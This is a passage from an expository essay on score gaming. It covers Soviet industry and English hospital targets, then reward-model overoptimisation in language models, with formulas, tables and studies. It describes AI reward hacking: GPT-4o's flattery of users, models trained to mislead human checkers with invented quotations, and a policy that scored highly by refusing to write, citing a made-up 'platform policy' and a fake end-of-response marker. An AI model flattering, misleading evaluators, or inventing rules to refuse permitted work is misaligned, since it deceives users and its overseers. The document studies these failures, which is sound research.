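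*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) groups the gaming in Soviet industry into three types, drawing on Berliner's later work and on Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958). The first is the ratchet effect, which arose because planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who did very well would face a harder target. Nove remarked that a wise director fulfilled the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Clinics scored under the "model of end results" have a similar reason to hold back.

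A threshold effect occurs when everyone faces the same target. Those below it try harder, but those above it can let their work slip. Planners could not easily reduce both the ratchet effect and the threshold effect, because a common target weakens the first and strengthens the second, while individual targets based on past results do the opposite. The third type, output distortion, is meeting the target at the expense of something nobody measures. In factories this was often quality, and complaints about it lasted from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

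Nove and Berliner both found that the bodies overseeing a factory tolerated or even encouraged gaming because they depended on the same numbers as its director. Dairi described the same arrangement in schools.

Rewards must therefore be part of the explanation, along with poor measurement of quality. Granick (1978) rejects treating Soviet managers as bureaucrats who merely followed rules, because such bureaucrats would gain or lose nothing by the success indicators, whereas managers had a lot at stake. The rewards also affected which targets managers took seriously. Enterprises usually fulfilled their annual production plans but carried out only 80% to 90% of their plans for new technology, which brought them smaller rewards. Managers could often just pretend to adopt new methods of organisation, because there was little to see apart from the paperwork.

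Factories are an imperfect control, though. Planners could count tonnes of steel, but as in schools, the score left out part of quality. Factory managers also had stronger financial incentives than teachers did. If factories had as much gaming as schools, stronger incentives could have offset the easier measurement. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the amount of gaming in the two sectors.

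A clearer difference is who could discover the defect. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car and legally discredit it, which is much harder with a high-school graduate. Soviet customers had little power to refuse bad goods when supplies were short, but they did notice the defects. When machine builders neglected spare parts, for instance, the factories that used the machines made the parts themselves. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour might not find out for years. Gaming was common in factories too, but its results were harder to hide from the people who used the product.

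### English hospitals and Soviet targets

From 2001 the British government published annual ratings that gave each English health-service organisation, known as a trust, from zero to three stars. The fifth and last set appeared in July 2005. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked dismissal. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe the ratings as "naming and shaming" and call the system "targets and terror". They took the three types of gaming from the Soviet literature and looked for them in England.

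The official results were impressive. The share of patients spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, according to the official figures, compared with 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but before the ratings some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards the stars, even the worst reached nearly 70%. The target seems to have changed behaviour only when managers had something to lose.

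Bevan and Hood found all three Soviet types of gaming. Earlier research had identified ratchet effects in the health service's cost targets in the 1990s. Ambulance services aimed to reach the 75% threshold but not exceed it, and critics accused some of moving depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people quickly. Output distortions were the most common type and varied a good deal.

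Some responses to the targets were falsification. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Other responses were formalism, which met the wording of a target but not its purpose. Patients were supposed to move from a trolley to a hospital bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of bringing them in.

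In the most serious case, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. New patients did see a doctor sooner, just as the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example does teach basic skills.

Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of the organisations had gamed their figures. These limits are rough because nobody had audited the data systematically and most of the evidence came from scattered inquiries. Bevan and Hood called this lack of systematic auditing the "audit hole". They suspected that ministers preferred not to look for gaming, as Soviet supervisors had. They proposed regular data audits, in-person inspections and some unpredictability in what assessors would check.

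Patient surveys are close to an audit measure. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and the first official figure describes most trusts rather than an average. Still, the survey figure rose by eight points, so hospitals had not simply invented the improvement. The gap between the official and survey figures also did not grow, although the target had become stricter.

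Later opinion of the targets has been more favourable. A London School of Economics account of Bevan's research quotes the author Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that targets and terror had worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". This is compatible with what happened to the eye patients. But the star ratings were a poor guide to overall medical quality. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

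The English study offers some evidence that Soviet experience transfers to other settings, but it is not a demanding test. The same types of gaming appeared in a democracy with a free press and partly independent regulators, so they did not depend on Soviet politics. However, Bevan and Hood were looking for types they already knew, and could easily have missed any that exist only in the English system. English managers also had careers to protect, as Soviet directors did, so extending the comparison to a program, which has no career, would be a much bigger step.

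### Six predictions

The theories and the historical cases together lead to six predictions about a policy trained on an incomplete score.

1. Effort moves to what the score counts. This follows from general theory alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and the omitted-attributes theorem both imply it, and nobody needs to know anything about Soviet hospitals to expect it.

2. The outward form of good work appears without its substance. Theory gives this only with an extra assumption, that the form costs less than the substance and the scorer cannot tell them apart. Meyer and Rowan expect it in organisations that need to look respectable, but their reasons do not apply directly to a policy. The Soviet evidence is useful for identifying particular forms to look for, such as the pledge that restates an existing duty or the comment that would fit any lesson.

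3. The gap between score and quality grows with pressure. This follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem if the proxy stays fixed and the pressure goes far enough, although quality may rise at first. The historical evidence is weak. Soviet schools had no independent test that officials repeated over the decades, and the English gap did not grow in two years. Overoptimisation curves for reward models offer a much more direct test.

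4. The gap is larger where quality is harder to check. Theory supports this too, especially Meyer and Rowan's scale. The Soviet evidence complicates it, because factories gamed their targets as well. A fair test needs an audit measure for each kind of task, not a count of the gaming that somebody caught.

5. Added criteria move the gaming and do not end it. The theorem implies this for any fixed list that still leaves out something important. But someone who can see what the policy is neglecting may be able to fix the list, so the prediction needs evidence that overseers usually can't. The Soviet cases supply some, such as the gopher counts that followed the sedentary complexes and the lesson observations that a deputy head with a quota made up.

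6. When someone punishes a visible sign of gaming, the sign disappears and the practice continues. None of these theories includes a supervisor who sees only the sign, so this prediction depends most on the historical cases, and they support it only in part. Soviet heads who would not tolerate failing marks got fewer failing marks from pupils who knew no more mathematics, but a failing mark is a sign of poor results and not of gaming. The English trolleys are a similar case, since the target removed the word "trolley" and left the patient in the hallway. Applying this to signs of gaming itself is a guess from analogy. It is also the prediction with the most practical importance for a developer who wants to train the gaming out of a model.

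## How a reward model scores work and what happens when its score is pursued

Experiments on language models can show how the gap between score and quality changes as pressure to raise the score grows, which the Soviet records cannot. Researchers can train a model to raise a proxy score, pause at any point, and score its answers with a separate measure that serves the same purpose as the 1992 diagnostic test.

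### From comparisons to a score

A reward model, which learns from evaluators' choices between pairs of answers, is usually a language model modified to output a single number, r, instead of text. The developer adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible across all the pairs:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The logarithm is natural, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) explains that σ of the difference in scores is, in this setup, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the first answer.

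Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. Then σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, σ(−1) = 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which pushes the scores towards the right order. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69 on each pair, because it gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

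Only differences between scores matter here, so a proxy's errors do harm only when they change how answers rank. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by it does no harm.

Some of these errors come from the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator misses an invented dose in an answer about a medicine and prefers that answer, for its clear layout, to one with the correct dose. Scoring the wrong answer higher then reduces the reward model's loss. Another 10,000 comparisons with the same mistake would make the model better at predicting evaluators' preferences but not at judging doses. Evaluators were also misled in an early experiment with human feedback, where a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

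### Two ways to pursue the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a request, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. A larger n selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. In Baldo and colleagues' training runs, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt. The training procedure compared each answer's reward with the average of the 16, then made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

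Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the procedure tries to maximise

average r − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average this over the answers the trained policy gives. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. If "almost none" means 1%, this change alone comes to

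0.6 × log(0.60 ÷ 0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.40 ÷ 0.99) = 2.1

The unit is the nat. With λ at 0.1, the new habit would be worth adopting only if it raised the average reward by more than 0.21.

The penalty exists because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training comparisons. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy where the reward model's errors are small.

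Best-of-n selection also moves the answers away from the starting model's usual ones, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This distance is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so a developer has to generate many more answers to increase it a little.

### An experiment with a gold model

Most research on overoptimisation builds on an OpenAI experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how true quality changes as a model is optimised harder against a reward model. Paying people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

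The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning against each proxy, usually without a drift penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. Neither the selection nor the reinforcement learning used these scores, so they served as an audit measure.

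On average, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers also printed the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
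| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer from ten candidates, but with thirty or more it always scored a wrong answer higher than the right one. Results for a single question are erratic, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

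The amount of data also mattered. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 they would get by giving both options even odds. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, but training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method. R is the rise in the gold score since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

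- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1).

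The table uses invented values: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 20.1 | 403 | out of reach | 0 |

The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per request. The gain is gone at d = 4, but getting there would take about 24 million answers per request. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In this example, its gain peaks at d = 7.4 and is gone at d = 20.1.

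The formulas describe data, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were later and higher. Larger policies began with better answers and gained less from training, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence as smaller ones.

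### Why quality falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in quality. The developer gets half the improvement that the score indicates, but selecting more strongly for the score still raises quality.

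Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons. A reward model can then learn to reward length, and will keep doing so after extra length stops helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, whose proxy leaves out things people care about.

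Other researchers have since found the same curve in newer models and other kinds of score. Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter open model, to write replies as a clinical counsellor. Their reward model predicted the preferences of clinical psychologists, and its score kept rising throughout training. But the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A second policy was trained to write stories that human readers would prefer, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. People supplied the preferences in both cases, so the pattern does not depend on a gold model writing the labels.

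Rubric rewards can produce the curve too. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

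When an imperfect proxy is pursued, quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains which of these patterns to expect when every answer is either right or wrong.

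Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, this depends mainly on which group has the higher average score. When n is large, it depends on which group's scores are more spread out, because the wider group produces more extreme scores. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. For bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

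n = exp((difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

If the averages differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.3, this gives about 260 answers. It gives only 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5.

Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. These were mathematics and programming problems, so a program could have picked out a right answer whenever there was one. With that check, extra answers would never have hurt, but developers get this protection only if they use the check as the score.

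### What a drift penalty can do

Gao and colleagues also tested drift penalties of different strengths. At a given distance from the starting model, a stronger penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. It also made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would. A penalty can therefore keep a policy from passing the peak gold score, but it did not raise that peak in these experiments. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

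Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A policy can then give its usual answers almost all the time and, very occasionally, one with an extremely high score.

The table below uses invented numbers to show a policy that raises its average score by 10 in this way. The starting model gives an answer scoring s with probability 1/s³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−s) in the light-tailed case.

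| Score of the rare answer | How often the policy gives it | Drift, heavy tail (nats) | Drift, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the drift shrinks towards zero as the rare answer's score grows, so the penalty becomes negligible whatever the value of λ. The proxy score rises a lot, but 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are no better than before.

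The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of drift and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the drift penalty can raise true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore puzzling, because their policies got worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality and that the answers the proxy overrated most tended to be bad. A drift penalty cannot fix this, because it penalizes a change that improves an answer as much as an equally large change that makes it worse.

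A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The drop was only 14 questions, but in a larger test after training, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The KL figure may also understate the total drift. If it is an average per token (a word or piece of a word), a 500-token answer could have drifted by more than 3 nats.

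### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping would have kept Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy at 3.69 instead of letting it fall to 3.37. To stop at the peak, a developer needs an audit measure that shows where it is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, among other tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

Yano and colleagues suggest a rule for when best-of-n should stop generating answers. The rule fits two bell curves to the proxy scores and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the right answers. It stops when it predicts that the top scores of wrong answers have caught up with those of right answers. On problems where extra answers lowered accuracy, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer answers. But it relies on the proxy scoring right answers higher on average, and the researchers have not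 tested it on open-ended tasks.

The right stopping point also depends on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true quality can never exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

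σ is now the spread in quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Suppose σ is 1, p is 0.001 and M is 300,000. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 and the improvement can be at most 3.6. Permitting more than 6.4 nats of drift would not raise this limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to make use of it.

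In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40%. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a mistake that all the evaluators share would not. The researchers selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they have not yet tested the rule on a policy in training or with human preferences.

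Instead of stopping, a developer can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later work in which retraining slowed overoptimisation and the gains shrank with each round. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, the next policy still gamed it.

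### When the gold measure is also a model

The gold model in the 2022 experiment scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so it ranked the wrong answer to the riddle higher. An experiment that treats this model's scores as the truth would count the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues' curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model may itself depart from what people want. They call this second gap the main limitation of their work. It includes cases where evaluators choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted, as happened with the robotic hand. They also warn that the curves might break down once policies become capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

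Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a newer and much larger gold model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller models as judges, and then trained policies on the judges' scores. When the judges gave a score straight away, the same rise and fall appeared. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it.

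Other judges learned to write out their reasoning before giving a score, using the gold model's reasoning as examples. The gold model gave increasingly high scores to policies trained with these judges, with a sharp improvement after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced a refusal that cited a supposed "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 examples that the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

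The gold model's instructions already included rules against such tricks. The researchers tried several further changes, but the gold model still gave the refusals high scores. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different model as judge, the policy scored 89.6%, above the much larger Gemini 2.5. Early stopping would not have helped, because the gold score was still rising when the policy was refusing to write essays.

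## What models learn when quality cannot be checked

Training on a flawed measure occasionally produces something as blatant as a model that refuses to write an essay and gets a high score for it. More often, models learn habits that could pass for ordinary bad work, such as padding. A habit counts as gaming if training on the score makes it more common. A small model that recommends the wrong dose because it never learned the right one has given a poor answer, but it has not gamed the score.

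The clearest way to show gaming is to measure both score and quality before and after training, but only some of the studies below do this. Others examine only the scorer, which shows what a policy could exploit but not whether any policy learned to exploit it. The rest test finished models, whose faults may have several causes.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied the scorers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions had been through similar editing. In their example of vagueness, which is about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.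 The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

Four reward models and three general-purpose language models compared the versions, and three people judged each pair. The models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, because people liked lists too. A policy that learns to write lists may therefore be giving readers what they want. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models were close to that, but general-purpose models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

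The comparisons used to train the reward models explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 of them, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn such a mild tendency into a strong one. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

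Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always marked worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features the models had not over-rewarded before retraining. A developer can correct a bias after identifying it, but needs people's judgements to know how much to correct it.

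### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which until then had limited the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

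Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a reasonable proxy for quality in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can press one as soon as the answer appears, before they know whether the advice was good. For example, someone who is told that quitting a job is a brave decision may well press thumbs-up right away.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response.

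The trial could not serve as an audit measure for flattery, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in the reward. The expert testers came closer, since their opinions were not used in training, but they had only an impression to weigh against favourable metrics. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

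This is good evidence that users' approval can be a poor measure of the quality of advice in a product used by millions. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Answers that persuade without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests.

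Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved before training | After training |
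|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics than the untrained models did, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. They also wrote more tangled programs, so the students relied more on tests. One trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

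Researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but a later attempt to repeat it has considerably weakened that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll found that the training software had cut each story from roughly 5,000 tokens to about the first 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the text that was left did not contain the answer. The reward model was given none of the story. When Fluri and colleagues ran the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

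The policy could therefore rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full text of the story, switched to a newer policy that could read it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

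In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests on people. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the problems intact. Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed in the same paper, arguing that popular training software often shortens texts and that a judge without the story resembles a person with no time to read it.

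The table still describes how those models affected those readers, but it no longer shows what normal training does. The two experiments are more useful together. In one, the scorer had no access to the facts and could reward only how an argument sounded, much as Dairi's inspectors noticed how briskly pupils answered when they observed lessons in subjects they did not know. In the other, both the policy and the scorer had the facts, and training made the answers more accurate.

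### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is meant to give the scorer some of those facts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and a trusted reference answer, and writes a list of criteria for that question.
2. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
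3. The policy writes 16 answers, and a judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the points formula for polyclinics. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm.

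The table scores two invented answers against a shortened version of the rubric for this question. Answer A is brief and recommends 150 mEq. Answer B is long and covers nearly everything, including the danger of correcting too quickly, but recommends the full 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
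| Explains why doctors correct only part at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Pitfall: does not leave out the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

A strict judge gives both answers 3.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.68, although B recommends five times the safe dose. A lenient judge that credits B for half of the fourth criterion gives B 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81, so B scores higher than A. So far, this is only a badly weighted rubric. It becomes gaming if training on these scores makes answers like B more common.

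Rubrics improved the model in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, their best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. It also scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result matters more here because a model cannot gain marks on multiple-choice questions by sounding thorough.

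In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, without adding up weights. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls in the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how a model will go wrong.

### Errors by the judge

Scale AI, where Gunjal's team worked, followed this with a study of what can go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with either a strong judge or a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. Three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

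Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected. With the weak judge, this share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Any judge will sometimes credit a criterion that an answer has not met. The trend distinguishes gaming from these ordinary mistakes, because mistakes unrelated to what the policy was learning would not make up a growing share of its new credits.

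The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by the end. The researchers also found that they could detect the turning point without outside judges by measuring how likely the policy was to produce its own rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

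The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts, and the answer met only some of them (36%).
- The judge credited something that the answer left unstated (35%).
- The answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduced gaming without changing its form.

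### Gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the answers had become better overall. They took the policy trained with the strong judge on medical questions and compared it with the original model. When the three outside models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

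| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

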